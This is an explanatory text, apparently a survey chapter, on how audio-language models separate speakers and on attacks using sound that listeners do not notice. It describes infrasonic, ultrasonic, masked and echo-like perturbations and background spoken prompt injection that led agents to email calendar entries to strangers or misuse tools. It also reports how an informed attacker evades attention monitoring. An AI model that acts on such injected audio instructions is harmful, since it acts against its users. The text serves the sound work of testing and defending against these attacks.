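Among more recent general models, Gemini 3.1 Pro is much better at matching voices. In *HEAR Who Said What*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on recordings that averaged about 90 seconds and four speakers. The models were given a sample of one speaker's voice and had to pick which of five sentences that speaker had said. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 86.4% of the time and GPT-4o Audio 43.5%, while most of the open models were close to the 20% expected from guessing.

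Lee and colleagues then tested whether the models relied on the voices. For questions such as "Which of these was also said by the person who said 'apple'?", they made a second version of the recording in which one of the sentences is in a different speaker's voice. The words and their order stay the same, but the right answer changes. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 96.2% on these questions with ordinary scoring, but only 47.6% with a stricter score for pairs, which a model that ignores voices must fail. GPT-4o Audio fell from 80.0% to 15.7%.

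The models often seem to have identified speakers by what they said. That strategy is sensible in an ordinary meeting, and people use it too. It becomes a problem when someone says something unexpected, such as a manager withdrawing an approval that everyone thought was settled. The new sentences were synthetic, which could have made the voices harder to match, although human annotators confirmed that each sounded like the intended speaker.

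### Errors that are not about hearing

A wrong answer about who said something can also come from poor reasoning. In *M3-SLU*, Kwon, Kang and colleagues (2025) asked models whether two remarks in a conversation came from the same person. Given the recordings, Qwen3-Omni answered 57.6% correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Kwon and colleagues conclude that models understand what people said but not who said it.

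Their control casts doubt on that explanation. A text-only model, Llama 3.1 8B, scored only 57.9% when given a correct transcript with every speaker labelled, so its errors could not have come from confusing voices. The questions may have been confusing, or the model may have been too small to answer them, and the same could be true of the models that received sound. A tester should first give the model under test a labelled transcript, because if it fails there, its score on the recording is not evidence about selective attention.

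*MSI-Bench* (Xiong, Shen and colleagues, 2026) separated the two causes of failure for 12 models in conversations between several people. The open models failed mainly because they could not make out what was said or who said it. The leading closed models still made mistakes when given clean transcripts, for instance about whose instructions applied to whom.

Even the leading models still do poorly when the important speech is in the background. In one part of the benchmark, the facts needed for an answer are only in speech that overlaps with louder talkers. Gemini 3.1 Pro fully met the requirements in 19.8% of the English cases, and the average across all model configurations was 7.0%. In the other five parts, Gemini scored between 70% and 85%. The background speech was quieter and sounded distant, so noise may have covered much of it. Testing people on the same recordings, or the models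 on the background speech alone, would show how much of it could be made out.

A voice assistant must also decide whether anyone is talking to it. In *Cocktail-Talker*, Jiang, Shimizu and colleagues (2026) simulated conversations among three or four people. After each turn, the model had to respond or stay silent. Qwen3-Omni and three other models that accept written instructions also received the speakers' names, roles and sexes. Qwen3-Omni made the right choice 60.0% of the time. But two models that cannot stay silent were right 42.4% of the time, so a model that never spoke would have scored 57.6%. A model that Jiang and colleagues trained for the task reached 93.1%.

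Xiong and colleagues found that a model can do well overall and still lack this skill. Gemini 3.5 Flash had the second-best overall score in English, yet it responded in 48.2% of the cases where people were still talking to one another. The older Qwen2-Audio responded in only 5.7% of them, because it hardly responded to anything.

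## Sounds that a model acts on and a listener does not notice

A speech model can respond to sound that the user does not notice, so the user has no reason to doubt the answer or stop the assistant from acting on it. An attacker can use such sound to make the model fail or follow an instruction that the user did not give. In the second kind of attack, which security researchers call prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions into material that the model processes, and the model treats them as the user's own.

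These attacks rely on four facts about hearing. People can't hear very low or very high frequencies, and they miss quiet sounds beneath louder ones. They mistake some changes in a recording for ordinary room echo. They also ignore much of the speech they hear because it isn't meant for them.

### Sound outside the range of hearing

The range of human hearing is usually given as 20 Hz to 20,000 Hz, but these limits are approximate. Most adults lose some of the highest frequencies with age, and people can detect sounds somewhat below 20 Hz if they are intense enough. Microphones have different limits, so a sound that nobody in the room heard can still affect a recording.

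Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Inaudible Inputs to Model Failures*, tested sounds below 20 Hz. In their scenario, an attacker plays such a sound near someone who is talking to a model. The sound carries no instruction and only makes the model less accurate, while the user should hear nothing unusual. The attacker needs no access to the model, and the researchers used the same sound against all six models they tested.

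The largest loss of accuracy was in recognising a speaker's emotion, where StepAudio2 Mini's accuracy fell from 75% to 8%. The table gives the accuracy of all six models on that task.

| Model | Clean | Random noise | Recorded everyday noise | Low-frequency sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StepAudio2 Mini | 75% | 12% | 11.3% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 47% | 12% | 11.3% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 40% | 17% | 13.3% | 12% |
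| Qwen3-Omni | 29% | 12% | 11.0% | 8% |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 18% | 9% | 9.3% | 10% |
| GPT-audio-mini | 9% | 2% | 3.3% | 0% |

On multiple-choice questions about speech, sounds and music, the low-frequency sound lowered the models' scores by an average of 13.1 points. Random and everyday noise of the same average strength lowered them nearly as much, and the difference was not significant. But people barely noticed the low-frequency sound. On a scale from 1 (completely imperceptible) to 7, 112 student volunteers gave it an average rating of 1.33, compared with 1.17 for clean recordings and at least 3.75 for every other kind of interference.

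The loss of 67 points also reflects StepAudio2's starting accuracy, which was the highest of the six models. With the low-frequency sound, all six scored below the roughly 12.5% that random guessing would get on recordings of eight emotions.

The researchers simulated the attack by adding the sound to the files digitally, and never played it through the air to a model's microphone. They cite measurements in which ordinary phones recorded explosions at frequencies near 10 and 20 Hz, though the phones weakened and distorted the sound. They acknowledge that a laptop or phone loudspeaker may not produce such frequencies strongly enough, so a real attacker would probably need special equipment. The same problem affects the audibility ratings, because the volunteers listened through ordinary headphones or loudspeakers. The study is good evidence that a low-frequency component in a file can make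 these models fail, but it doesn't show that anyone could cause the failure in a real room.

A recording sampled at 16,000 Hz can't contain ultrasound, which is above the range of hearing. Ultrasound can still affect a model, because microphones respond imperfectly and can turn part of it into sound at speech frequencies. In 2017, DolphinAttack used this effect to send commands to voice assistants. More recently, Ling, Hu and colleagues reported in *Sirens' Whisper* that near-ultrasonic sound from ordinary devices could carry spoken instructions to commercial models, and that listeners could not tell it from background sound alone.

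### Sound hidden beneath a louder one

A person who can hear a watch ticking in a silent bedroom can't hear it beside a running tap. In quiet, a person can't hear a sound below a certain level, which depends on the sound's frequency. A louder sound raises that level at its own frequency and at nearby ones, especially higher ones. The raised level is called the masking threshold. This is energetic masking with the roles reversed, because the speech or music that the person wants to hear is now the masker.

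Music compression formats such as MP3 rely on this threshold. Storing music with fewer bits creates rounding errors, which sound like noise. An encoder divides the music into short stretches and frequency bands and estimates the masking threshold in each. It then rounds as coarsely as it can while keeping the noise below the threshold. If the music in one band is at 70 dB and the threshold there is 46 dB, the noise has to be only 24 dB weaker than the music to go unheard. Each bit lowers the noise by about 6 dB, so four bits per sample are enough, compared with 16 on a CD.

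Someone who can edit a recording can add sound that is meant for a model and masked from listeners by the original speech or music. A model's spectrogram does not apply human masking, so the added sound stays in the input. It can even be the strongest sound in its own cell of the spectrogram, because a loud sound also masks neighbouring frequencies where it has little energy itself. In 2018, Carlini and Wagner altered recordings so that a recogniser called DeepSpeech transcribed words of their choosing. A year later, Schönherr and colleagues used masking to hide such changes from listeners.

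### Using masked changes to protect a voice

The same gap can protect people from voice cloning, in which software imitates a person from recordings that fraudsters can find on social media. *E2E-VGuard* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to alter a recording before its owner posts it. People still hear the same person saying the same words, but the cloning software receives misleading information about the voice. The recogniser that prepares transcripts for the software also gets the words wrong, so the software learns poor pronunciation.

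To limit how audible the change is, the researchers calculate how far the added sound rises above the masking threshold, averaged over all frequencies:

average excess = (1/F) × Σ max(0, p(f) − θ(f))

Here F is the number of frequencies, p(f) is the level of the added sound at frequency f, and θ(f) is the masking threshold at that frequency. Suppose the thresholds at three frequencies are 50, 45 and 40 dB, and the added sound is at 42, 48 and 38 dB. Only the second level exceeds its threshold, by 3 dB, so the average excess is 1 dB. If the average were zero, nobody should be able to hear the change. The method keeps the average low but does not force it to zero, because stronger changes protect the voice better.

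Zhang and colleagues tested the method on commercial cloning services from ByteDance, Alibaba and MiniMax. They measured how similar each cloned voice was to the real one, treating scores below 0.25 as low similarity. The average score fell from 0.689 for unprotected recordings to 0.203 for protected ones.

People could hear the difference. In a survey, 36 volunteers rated protected speech 3.52 out of 5 on average and the originals 4.79. The researchers claim only that the protected recordings remain usable, which may be enough for someone posting a video. An attacker has less freedom to make audible changes, because a user who hears something odd may become suspicious.

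A fraudster might try to clean up a protected recording before cloning the voice. On two open cloning systems, average similarity was only about 0.25 after noise removal and stayed below 0.16 after MP3 compression. Because an MP3 encoder can discard much of the detail below the masking threshold, the low similarity after compression may be another sign that part of the change lay above that threshold. The protection also survived when phones recorded the speech from a laptop about a metre away, with similarity of about 0.07, compared with 0.49 for unprotected speech.

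### Changes that pass for room echo

If a reflection of a voice arrives within a few hundredths of a second of the direct sound, people usually hear a single voice with a slightly different tone and sense of space. Recordings vary in this way all the time, so even if listeners notice a little extra echo, it sounds natural and they have no reason to suspect anything.

Chen and colleagues exploited this with a system called AudioHijack. The attacker alters audio that someone else will later give to an assistant, such as an online video or a meeting recording, but can't see or change what the user asks. The user should hear the expected recording with what seems to be natural echo, but the study didn't test this with listeners. Its evidence that people would not notice the changes comes from calculated measures of sound quality.

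The attacker also needs the model's weights, the numbers that it learned in training. Developers have published the weights of many audio-language models, and Chen and colleagues tested 13 of these models. They prepared each altered recording with one set of user requests and tested it with another. They tried to make the models misbehave in ways that ranged from refusing a harmless request to emailing the user's calendar entries to a stranger. On average, the attacks succeeded 79% to 96% of the time, depending on the kind of misbehaviour.

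Some conditions made the attack less reliable. With the smallest model, the success rate fell from 97% for a one-minute recording to 58% for a ten-minute one when the altered part stayed the same length. In the calendar test, the success rate against Voxtral Mini, a model from Mistral AI, was only 59% because the model often prompted the user for confirmation before sending the email.

The attack also affected three commercial voice agents, one from Microsoft and two from Mistral AI. Success rates ranged from 14% to 98%, depending on the agent and the intended behaviour, and from 41% to 65% for unauthorised use of tools. But the researchers had prepared the recordings on public models closely related to these agents, and sent only those that had already worked on the public models. The rates therefore measure how often a working attack also works on a related product, and are weak evidence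 about products with no close relative whose weights are public.

### Speech that is not meant for the listener

When a podcast host says "now send this episode to a friend", a person summarising the episode for a colleague understands that the host is addressing the audience and doesn't send anything. Listeners judge this from who is talking, where the voice comes from and what the conversation is about. The person and the model both detect the words, but they differ in how they respond. An audio-language model may have difficulty distinguishing a user's request from speech in the recording to be summarised, because both can reach it as sound.

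*Evaluating Robustness of Large Audio Language Models to Audio Injection* (Hou, He and colleagues, 2025) tested how five models respond when an attacker adds speech or other sounds to a recording. In one test, the user typed a question about a spoken passage, and an added voice asked a different question. For example, the user asked about the limitations of web-based visualisation systems, and the voice asked about their strengths. In another test, the researchers added an everyday sound, such as running water, to a conversation. In a third, they added a prejudiced remark about men or women and asked the model about the speaker's abilities.

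The first two columns of results show how often each model resisted the addition. The last column compares ratings of the model's answers with and without the prejudiced remark, where 1 means the ratings did not change.

| Model | Resisted the rival question | Resisted the added sound | Stability after the prejudiced remark |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Audio | 3% | 26% | 0.99 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 10% | 10% | 0.71 |
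| SALMONN | 48% | 64% | 0.77 |
| Qwen-omni-turbo | 92% | 32% | 0.43 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 94% | 19% | 0.83 |

GPT-4o Audio almost always acted on the rival question, but the prejudiced remark hardly affected it. Qwen-omni-turbo showed the opposite pattern. A single score for ignoring irrelevant sound would hide this difference.

Some of the errors may be reasonable answers. In one example, two people discuss the time and a meeting, and the model says they are in an office. After the researchers add the sound of a flushing toilet, the model changes its answer to a bathroom, and many people would probably do the same. The added voice asking a rival question is ambiguous too, because people often speak their questions to these models, and only the context suggests that the voice belongs to someone else. Volunteers checked a sample of the automatic grading, but the researchers did not test which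 additions listeners would have ignored. The scores therefore show how much the additions changed the models' answers, but not how far the models differ from people.

Models and listeners would differ more clearly on a spoken remark that listeners can check for themselves. In one recording from *Audio Hallucination Attacks* (2026), a voice wonders whether a car horn has just sounded, although the recording contains no horn. When asked about the horn, a model answered that it could be heard from 8 to 12 seconds. For sounds that would fit the scene, Qwen2.5-Omni accepted the false claim in 94.6% of cases when a voice in the recording made it and in 28.3% when it appeared only in the written question. The figures for Audio Flamingo 3 were 67.1% and 15.6%. Resistance to false claims in writing is therefore weak evidence that a model will resist the same claims in speech.

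An attacker near the user can add spoken instructions while the user is talking, without editing a recording. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this attack in *Piggybacking on Perception*, assuming the attacker has no access to the model. Some of the instructions were inaudible, some sounded like noise, and others were audible speech that a user might not understand, for example because it was in a foreign language. The researchers tested 11 AI agents, mostly in a simulated environment that recorded which tools the agents tried to use.

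The attacks on Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 69.1% of the time on average. That figure covers both sounds people can't hear and speech they can, so it is not the success rate for unnoticed sounds. In tests, volunteers had difficulty noticing or understanding some of the instructions, which suggests that at least part of the problem is a real difference in what users and models pick up from the same audio.

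Even without an attacker, an assistant that listens continuously must stay silent when someone says something irrelevant, and must also leave those words out of its later answer. For example, a user dictating a shopping list might stop to tell a child to put the biscuits back. The assistant could correctly stay silent but still add biscuits to the list by mistake.

*DuplexAct* (Dong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for live voice models that scores a model's immediate response separately from how well it follows through. The benchmark covers eight kinds of behaviour, including ignoring irrelevant speech, taking a turn and stopping when interrupted. Across all eight, the 14 models tested were weak at following through. A test that checks only whether the assistant stays silent could therefore miss many errors.

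### Whether a more capable listener is more exposed

Liu and colleagues argue that better hearing makes models more vulnerable, because they can recover instructions from sounds that people never notice. One result from AudioHijack fits this argument. The attack succeeded only 15% to 42% of the time on SpeechGPT, far less often than on the other 12 models. SpeechGPT represents sound with just 1,000 tokens, and Chen and colleagues think this gives an attacker too little fine detail to work with. Two other token-based models, with inventories of more than 16,000 tokens, resisted much less. The small selectivity gaps of some models also fit the argument, since words that a person would have missed can still influence the answer.

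Hou and colleagues found that models that followed written instructions better tended to resist added speech less well. That makes sense if a model tries to follow every instruction it receives. But the comparison covers only five models, so a correlation must be stronger than about 0.88 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. In the same data, models with better safety scores resisted added speech better in every test, and the effect of reasoning ability depended on the test.

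Other results are evidence against a simple link between a model's capability and its vulnerability to these sounds. AudioHijack worked on models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, so a smaller model is not necessarily safer. In the low-frequency study by Zhang and colleagues, all six models lost between 11 and 15 points on the multiple-choice questions, although their accuracy on clean recordings ranged from 61% to 75%. Training can also make a model better at choosing what to respond to, as Jiang and colleagues showed with a model trained to decide when to speak.

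The disagreement partly comes from treating two abilities as one. A model that picks up faint or unclear speech hears more instructions it could wrongly follow, while knowing whose speech to act on reduces the number it does follow. A tester can measure these abilities separately by using each recording twice. The tester first asks the model to transcribe a harmless instruction in the background, such as a request to add milk to a list. Then, in a new conversation, the tester plays the recording again with an unrelated request and checks whether the model adds the milk anyway. The scores below are invented.

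| Result | Model J | Model K |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribes the background instruction when asked | 90% | 30% |
| Acts on the instruction without being asked | 9% | 27% |

If each model acts only on instructions that it can transcribe, Model J acts on 10% of those (9/90) and Model K on 90% (27/30), so Model J is much less exposed even though it transcribes three times as many. If Model K's developers improved its transcription to Model J's level and changed nothing else, it would act on 81% of all instructions instead of 27%. This calculation applies only to added speech, because sounds like those in AudioHijack can change a model's answer without containing any words.

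## Testing inaudibility and the defences built on it

Researchers often call a hidden sound inaudible because people gave it a low rating for noise. In the low-frequency study by Zhang and colleagues, the average rating on a seven-point scale was only 0.16 points higher for altered recordings than for clean ones. If each of the 112 volunteers gave one rating per condition, the total difference is about 18 points. Eighteen people may each have heard a faint sound, or three may have found the sound highly noticeable while the other 109 heard no difference. The median rating was 1 in both conditions, which fits either pattern.

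Ratings also depend on how willing people are to report a sound they are unsure about. Lesmes, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds*, describe the same problem with yes-or-no answers. Suppose two people can hear a faint sound equally well, but one reports noise in 2.5% of clean clips and the other in 40%. Under a standard model of detection, the cautious listener might report noise in 17% of altered clips and the other in 77%. A group of cautious listeners can therefore make an audible sound look inaudible.

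### Four measures of audibility

| Measure | What a good result supports |
|---|---|
| Similarity score computed from the two files | The files differ little according to that formula |
| Opinion rating | People do not find the altered clip noticeably noisy |
| Forced choice between clean and altered clips | People can hardly tell the clips apart, even when they try |
| Questions to unwarned listeners after normal use | Users are unlikely to notice anything |

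Similarity scores are the weakest evidence that a change is inaudible because many of them don't account for how hearing works. One such score is the SNR, which treats the original recording as the signal and the change as the noise. Delaying a 1,000 Hz tone by half a millisecond turns every peak into a trough. The difference between the two files has twice the amplitude of the tone, which gives an SNR of −6 dB, yet the tone sounds the same. Conversely, a soft whistle during a pause might be easy to hear even with an SNR of 40 dB.

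Liu, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack*, compared such scores with the judgements of 200 volunteers. The correlation between SNR and people's ratings was only 0.18. When people chose which of two altered versions sounded more like the original, the correlation was 0.26 for SNR and 0.44 for the best existing score. The alterations included changes of pitch and speed, so the correlations might differ for faint added sounds alone.

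Listeners who haven't been warned about an attack give the most direct evidence of whether users would notice it. *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* (2018) describes a three-stage test with 25 listeners per sound. They first heard the sound and said whether anything seemed abnormal. They then learned that it contained a voice, listened again and wrote down any words they heard. After a third hearing, they chose from eight phrases. For five of the six sounds, only one or two listeners chose the right phrase, fewer than the roughly three expected from guessing.

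The paper concludes that the sounds are almost unnoticeable, but listeners can hear a sound without recognising the phrase in it. The first question is the relevant one for that claim. It also needs a control group that hears the clean recording, since some people report noise there too. Each person can take the test unwarned only once, so it needs many people. If none of 25 listeners notices a sound, the true rate of noticing could still be as high as about 11%.

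### Forced choice and d′

In a two-interval forced-choice test, the listener hears the clean and altered clips in random order and must say which one is altered, so a cautious listener can't answer that neither clip sounds noisy.

The result is usually converted to a sensitivity index called d′ (pronounced "d-prime"). The underlying model assumes that each clip leaves an impression of how altered it sounds, and that this impression varies randomly from one hearing to the next. With a standard deviation of 1 for each impression, d′ is the average difference between altered and clean clips. The difference between two independent impressions has a standard deviation of √2, and the listener is right whenever the altered clip leaves the stronger impression. This gives

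d′ = √2 × z(p)

where p is the proportion of correct choices and z(p) is its z-score, the point on a standard normal curve with that proportion of the area below it. A score of 50% gives a d′ of 0, 76% gives 1, and 92% gives 2.

Suppose 20 listeners complete 20 trials each and get 230 of the 400 right, which is 57.5%. If everyone were guessing and the trials were independent, the standard deviation of the score would be √(0.5 × 0.5 / 400), or 2.5 percentage points, so the result is three standard deviations above chance. The z-score for a proportion of 0.575 is 0.19, which gives a d′ of about 0.27. The sound is faintly detectable, so it would be wrong to call it inaudible.

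A score of exactly 50% wouldn't prove inaudibility either. With 10 right out of 20 trials, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 28% to 72%, which allows a d′ of up to about 0.8. With 200 right out of 400, the upper limit on d′ is about 0.17. Researchers should decide before the test how large a d′ they would consider negligible, and run enough trials to rule out anything larger.

Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019) show how much the question put to listeners affects the results in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*. They recruited 80 people online and tested two kinds of altered speech, one made with Carlini and Wagner's earlier method and one that used masking to hide the change. Some people heard single clips and said whether there was any background noise, which they reported for 19% of the clean clips. Others heard a clean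 and an altered clip and chose the more natural one. For single clips, d′ is the z-score of the proportion of altered clips reported as noisy minus the z-score of the same proportion for clean clips. The d′ values below are approximate because they pool many people's answers.

| Altered speech | Heard noise in a single clip | Chose the clean clip from a pair | d′, single clips | d′, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
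| Earlier method | 66% | 82% | 1.29 | 1.29 |
| Hidden by masking | 23% | 66% | 0.14 | 0.58 |

The two tests gave consistent results for the more obvious change. For the masked change, the single-clip result did not differ significantly from the result for clean speech, but listeners still picked out the clean clip in two thirds of the pairs. Having a clean clip for comparison probably helped them notice a difference that they would not have recognised as noise. The single-clip result suggests that a user who hears only the altered recording might not suspect anything, but the paired result shows that the change is audible.

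Listeners may also hear a difference but misjudge which clip is altered. If the change resembles pleasant room echo, they may take the altered clip for the natural one and score, say, 35%. Over enough trials, a score that far below chance is evidence that they can hear the change. To avoid this confusion, the tester can first play a labelled clean clip and then ask which of two unlabelled clips matches it, though this design needs a different formula for d′.

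### Listeners, equipment, room and practice

An average can hide a few people with very good hearing. In the example above, the total would also be 230 correct answers if 17 listeners guessed and got 10 out of 20 each, while the other three got every trial right. The sound would be inaudible to most people and obvious to some. Researchers should therefore report each listener's score and retest the best listeners with new trials, because luck alone can produce high scores. If 20 people all guess, there is about a one in three chance that at least one of them gets 15 or more out of 20.

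The equipment must be able to play the added sound. If a laptop loudspeaker can't produce it, listeners are rating a recording without it. Before the test, a measurement microphone at the listener's position can confirm that the sound is present. Playing a stronger version of the same sound, which people should be able to hear, checks both the listeners and the equipment. The test should also give listeners no visual cues. In *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (2023), 25 colleagues and friends of the researchers judged clips in an online player that displayed the waveform, so some of them might have seen a change they couldn't hear.

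A quiet room is best for testing whether a sound is audible at all, because a fan or traffic could mask it. A test of whether users would notice the sound in a kitchen should include kitchen noise.

Listeners improve with practice. Qin and colleagues' listeners were about 3% better at picking out altered clips in the second half of the session. Examples of the altered sound, with feedback after each answer, would probably help more. Trained listeners provide a stricter test of the claim that nobody can hear a sound, but untrained listeners better represent ordinary users. Listeners' answers also depend on the other clips in the session. When Qin and colleagues ran the single-clip test with more obviously altered speech, people reported noise in 6% of the clean clips instead of 19%.

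Finally, listeners must hear the version of the sound that affects the model. Qin and colleagues' masked sounds always worked when the recogniser received the file directly, but never after simulated playback in a room. The researchers then made a version that worked in about half of the simulated room tests, but listeners reported noise in 83% of those clips. Combining the audibility of the first version with the success rate of the second would be misleading.

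### The low-frequency and AudioHijack studies

Neither the low-frequency study nor the AudioHijack study meets this standard. Zhang and colleagues asked for ratings without a forced choice, and the ratings apply only to people playing the files on ordinary headphones or loudspeakers. A forced-choice test would need equipment that can reproduce the low frequencies at the level they would reach at the model's microphone during an attack, within safe limits for the listeners.

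Chen and colleagues relied on calculated scores for AudioHijack. For speech, they report an SNR of 29 dB and a score of 3.16 on PESQ, a formula that predicts how people would rate speech quality, with a maximum of about 4.5. They computed both scores against a copy of the recording with ordinary echo added, rather than the original, so the scores leave out most of the echo's audible effect. Even so, a PESQ score of 3.16 predicts some loss of quality.

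This reference suits the claim that the result sounds like a natural recording, but it can't support the claim that people would hear no change. Two forced-choice tests would separate these claims, one comparing the altered recording with the original and the other comparing it with the ordinary echoing copy. If listeners could tell the recordings apart only in the first test, they could hear the echo but could not distinguish it from a normal one. A third test could ask people who don't know about the alteration to use an assistant to summarise the recording, then ask them whether anything had seemed odd.

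### Testing a defence

Tests of a defence should run the same model with and without it and measure four things:

1. **Altered sound:** how often the attack still works, and how often the user still gets a correct answer.
2. **Clean speech:** how much accuracy the defence costs when there is no attack.
3. **Real noise:** whether the defence mistakes traffic or music for an attack, or damages speech that is already hard to understand.
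4. **Informed attacker:** how well the defence works when the attacker knows about it and has prepared for it.

The first measurement needs both parts because a recogniser that no longer writes the attacker's sentence might still get the user's words wrong.

Zhang and colleagues' defence checks for unusual low-frequency energy and, if it detects any, prompts the user to repeat what they said. The model then receives both recordings and bases its answer on what they have in common. Across the six models, this raised mean accuracy under attack from 28.5% to 46.1% when the second recording was clean. The gain was smaller when the interference continued. The defence needs a person who can repeat the words, so it can't protect a model summarising a podcast.

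To test whether using a second recording harms performance on clean speech, the researchers made three models use one every time. Most scores changed little, but Qwen3-Omni's accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell from 75% to 62%, nearly as far as under the attack, which had lowered it to about 59%.

Unnecessary requests to repeat could be common. On recordings of emotional speech, the detector caught every altered file, but only 81.3% of the files it flagged were altered. If the test had equal numbers of clean and altered files, the detector flagged 23% of the clean ones. At that rate, users of a product where one recording in 1,000 is attacked would get about 230 unnecessary requests for each justified one.

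Yin, Xiao and colleagues (2026) mainly study real noise in *Focus Then Listen*. They placed an audio enhancer in front of three audio-language models. The enhancer separates speech from other sounds, and a language model uses the user's request to decide which of the two matters. For a request about speech, the enhancer mixes the separated speech with the original recording in equal parts. At an SNR of −10 dB, this lowered Audio Flamingo 3's word error rate from 27.5% to 25.4%, but made almost no difference on clean speech.

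Without the mixing, when Audio Flamingo 3 received only the separated speech, its error rate rose to 37.5%, probably because separation had distorted the words. The language models can also choose the wrong sound. On questions about sounds other than speech, one model never chose the non-speech sound, and another did so only 47.7% of the time.

Yin and colleagues did not test the enhancer against attacks, and its design suggests it would give limited protection. Even if separation removed a hidden sound completely, half of the final mix would still come from the original recording, so the hidden sound would be only 6 dB weaker. An added voice would probably remain at full strength because the enhancer treats all speech as wanted.

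A defence that works against existing attacks may fail once attackers prepare for it. Chen and colleagues found that warning a model about attacks in its instructions made little difference to most kinds of misbehaviour. Asking the model to check its own answer caught only 28% of attacks. Monitoring the model's internal attention weights caught 93%, but only 69% when the attacker knew about the monitoring. The lower figure is the better guide to security, because attackers can often find out how a product works. Researchers can report what the attacker knew and how often the attack succeeded without publishing a method that others could copy.

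### Limiting a model to what people can hear

Hidden sounds work because a model receives detail that people don't hear, so one proposed defence is to remove that detail. In *Dompteur*, Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues (2021) built a filter that removes sound below the masking threshold and all sound below 200 Hz or above 7,000 Hz, then trained a recogniser on the filtered speech. They expected attacks to remain possible but aimed to make them audible.

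An existing attack that hid its sound below the masking threshold never succeeded against the filtered recogniser. A version adapted to the filter succeeded on all 50 test recordings, but its added sound was only 3.4 dB weaker than the speech on average, compared with 8.7 dB for the original attack on an unfiltered recogniser. A stricter filter, which also removed sounds up to 12 dB above the threshold, reduced the successes to two, and in those the added sound was 15.6 dB stronger than the speech. With a margin of 14 dB, all 50 attempts failed, though the true success rate could still be as high as about 6%.

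Eisenhofer and colleagues also ran a listening test in which 355 people rated the altered clips alongside an unlabelled clean copy and a deliberately degraded one. They rated the altered clips that worked against the filtered recognisers as clearly worse. Ratings are adequate evidence here because the claim is that people can hear the alteration, and a reliable difference from the clean copy shows that they can.

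With a retrained recogniser, the basic filter raised the word error rate on clean speech only slightly, from 5.90% to 6.10%. Adding the 14 dB margin raised it to 7.83%, about a third more errors than without a filter. When an unmodified recogniser received filtered speech, its error rate rose to 8.74%, which suggests that it had been using detail that people can't hear. Developers who put such a filter in front of an existing audio-language model without retraining it might see a similar rise in errors.

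These figures come from 333 newspaper sentences read aloud, so they are weak evidence about other sounds. A smoke alarm is well within the 200 to 7,000 Hz range, but if it sounds faintly from another room while the television is on, the filter might remove it as masked, just when a person would benefit from a device that could detect it. A machine fault may first appear as a hum below 200 Hz or a whine above 7,000 Hz. The filter may also remove sounds that the recogniser needs from very quiet or breathy voices, and people who speak that way often already have trouble with voice products.

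It is also unclear whose hearing the filter should copy, since hearing differs so much between people. And because an audio file doesn't record how loud the sound will be when someone plays it, the filter has to assume a playback level. A user who turns up the volume may hear sounds that the filter classed as inaudible.

The filter does not protect against sounds that people hear but ignore, such as an instruction in the background of a video. It also may not stop changes that resemble room echo, because much of an echo is audible. Even an obvious noise reveals an attack only if someone is listening and realises that something is wrong.

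For a device that only takes spoken commands, the basic filter seems worth using despite its small drawback, provided that developers retrain the model and test it on a wide range of voices. An assistant that should also notice alarms or faulty machines would be safer if it used the full recording to identify sounds and warn the user, but accepted instructions only from the filtered version. Developers would still need to check that hidden sounds in the full recording can't trigger false warnings.

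## Assembling the tests and judging published benchmarks

Suppose customers complain that a kitchen voice assistant built on an audio-language model gets their commands wrong while they cook. An extractor fan may be drowning out the words, the model may be picking up words from the radio instead, or it may be guessing whenever speech is unclear. One evaluation can separate these causes if all its tests use the same talkers and sentences. The assistant and its scores are invented.

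### The recordings

The target speech consists of 240 five-word commands, such as "Order seven small green bowls", built like matrix-test sentences from five lists of ten words. Four people record the commands. The tester divides the commands into six sets of 40, assigns one SNR to each set, and mixes every command separately with each of five competing sounds. That makes 5 × 6 × 40 = 1,200 recordings, each with five scored words, for a total of 6,000 words. Each cell (one competing sound at one SNR) has 40 sentences and 200 words.

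The competing sounds are:

- steady speech-shaped noise
- kitchen sounds without speech, such as a running tap and frying
- a talker of the opposite sex to the target talker
- a talker of the same sex
- the same-sex talker played backwards

The SNRs range from −16 to +4 dB in 4 dB steps. A short adaptive test beforehand checks that these SNRs span the assistant's thresholds.

Before each recording, including those in steady noise, the model receives three seconds of the target talker's voice from another session, and it is prompted to report that person's words. Other trials serve as controls and test whether the model selects the target talker.

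| Additional trials | Number | What they measure |
|---|---|---|
| Clean target | 240 | The ceiling, and whether the six lists are equally hard |
| Glimpses alone, from the same-sex mixtures | 240 | Whether enough of the target is audible |
| Competing sound alone | 100 | How many words the model invents |
| Two talkers with conflicting details | 200 | Whose words the model reports |
| Voice sample of someone absent | 50 | Whether the model abstains |
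| Instruction in the background | 100 | Whether the model acts on words not meant for it |

The 200 two-talker trials use 100 equal-level mixtures twice each, once with a sample of each talker. For example, one talker might ask for the oven at 180 degrees and the other at 220. The background trials also use each of their 50 recordings twice, once for transcription and once with an unrelated request. The full set has 2,130 trials, including the 1,200 main recordings.

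### How precise the scores are

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of a proportion correct, p, measured on n independent items:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

A score of 50% correct on 200 words has a standard error of √(0.25/200), or about 3.5 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval extends about 7 points on either side.

Words in the same sentence are not independent, however. A dropped pan can cover a whole command, and a model that follows the wrong talker can lose all five words at once. If each sentence has m words, and ρ is the correlation between the scores of words in the same sentence, Miller's formula for grouped items becomes

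standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n × (1 + (m − 1)ρ))

A correlation of 0.3 raises the standard error to 5.2 points, and a correlation of 1 raises it to 7.9, the same as for 40 sentences scored as entirely right or entirely wrong. The correlation is probably highest with a same-sex talker, where the model may transcribe one whole sentence or the other. Miller found that adjusting for correlation tripled the standard error on a reading test with many questions about each passage.

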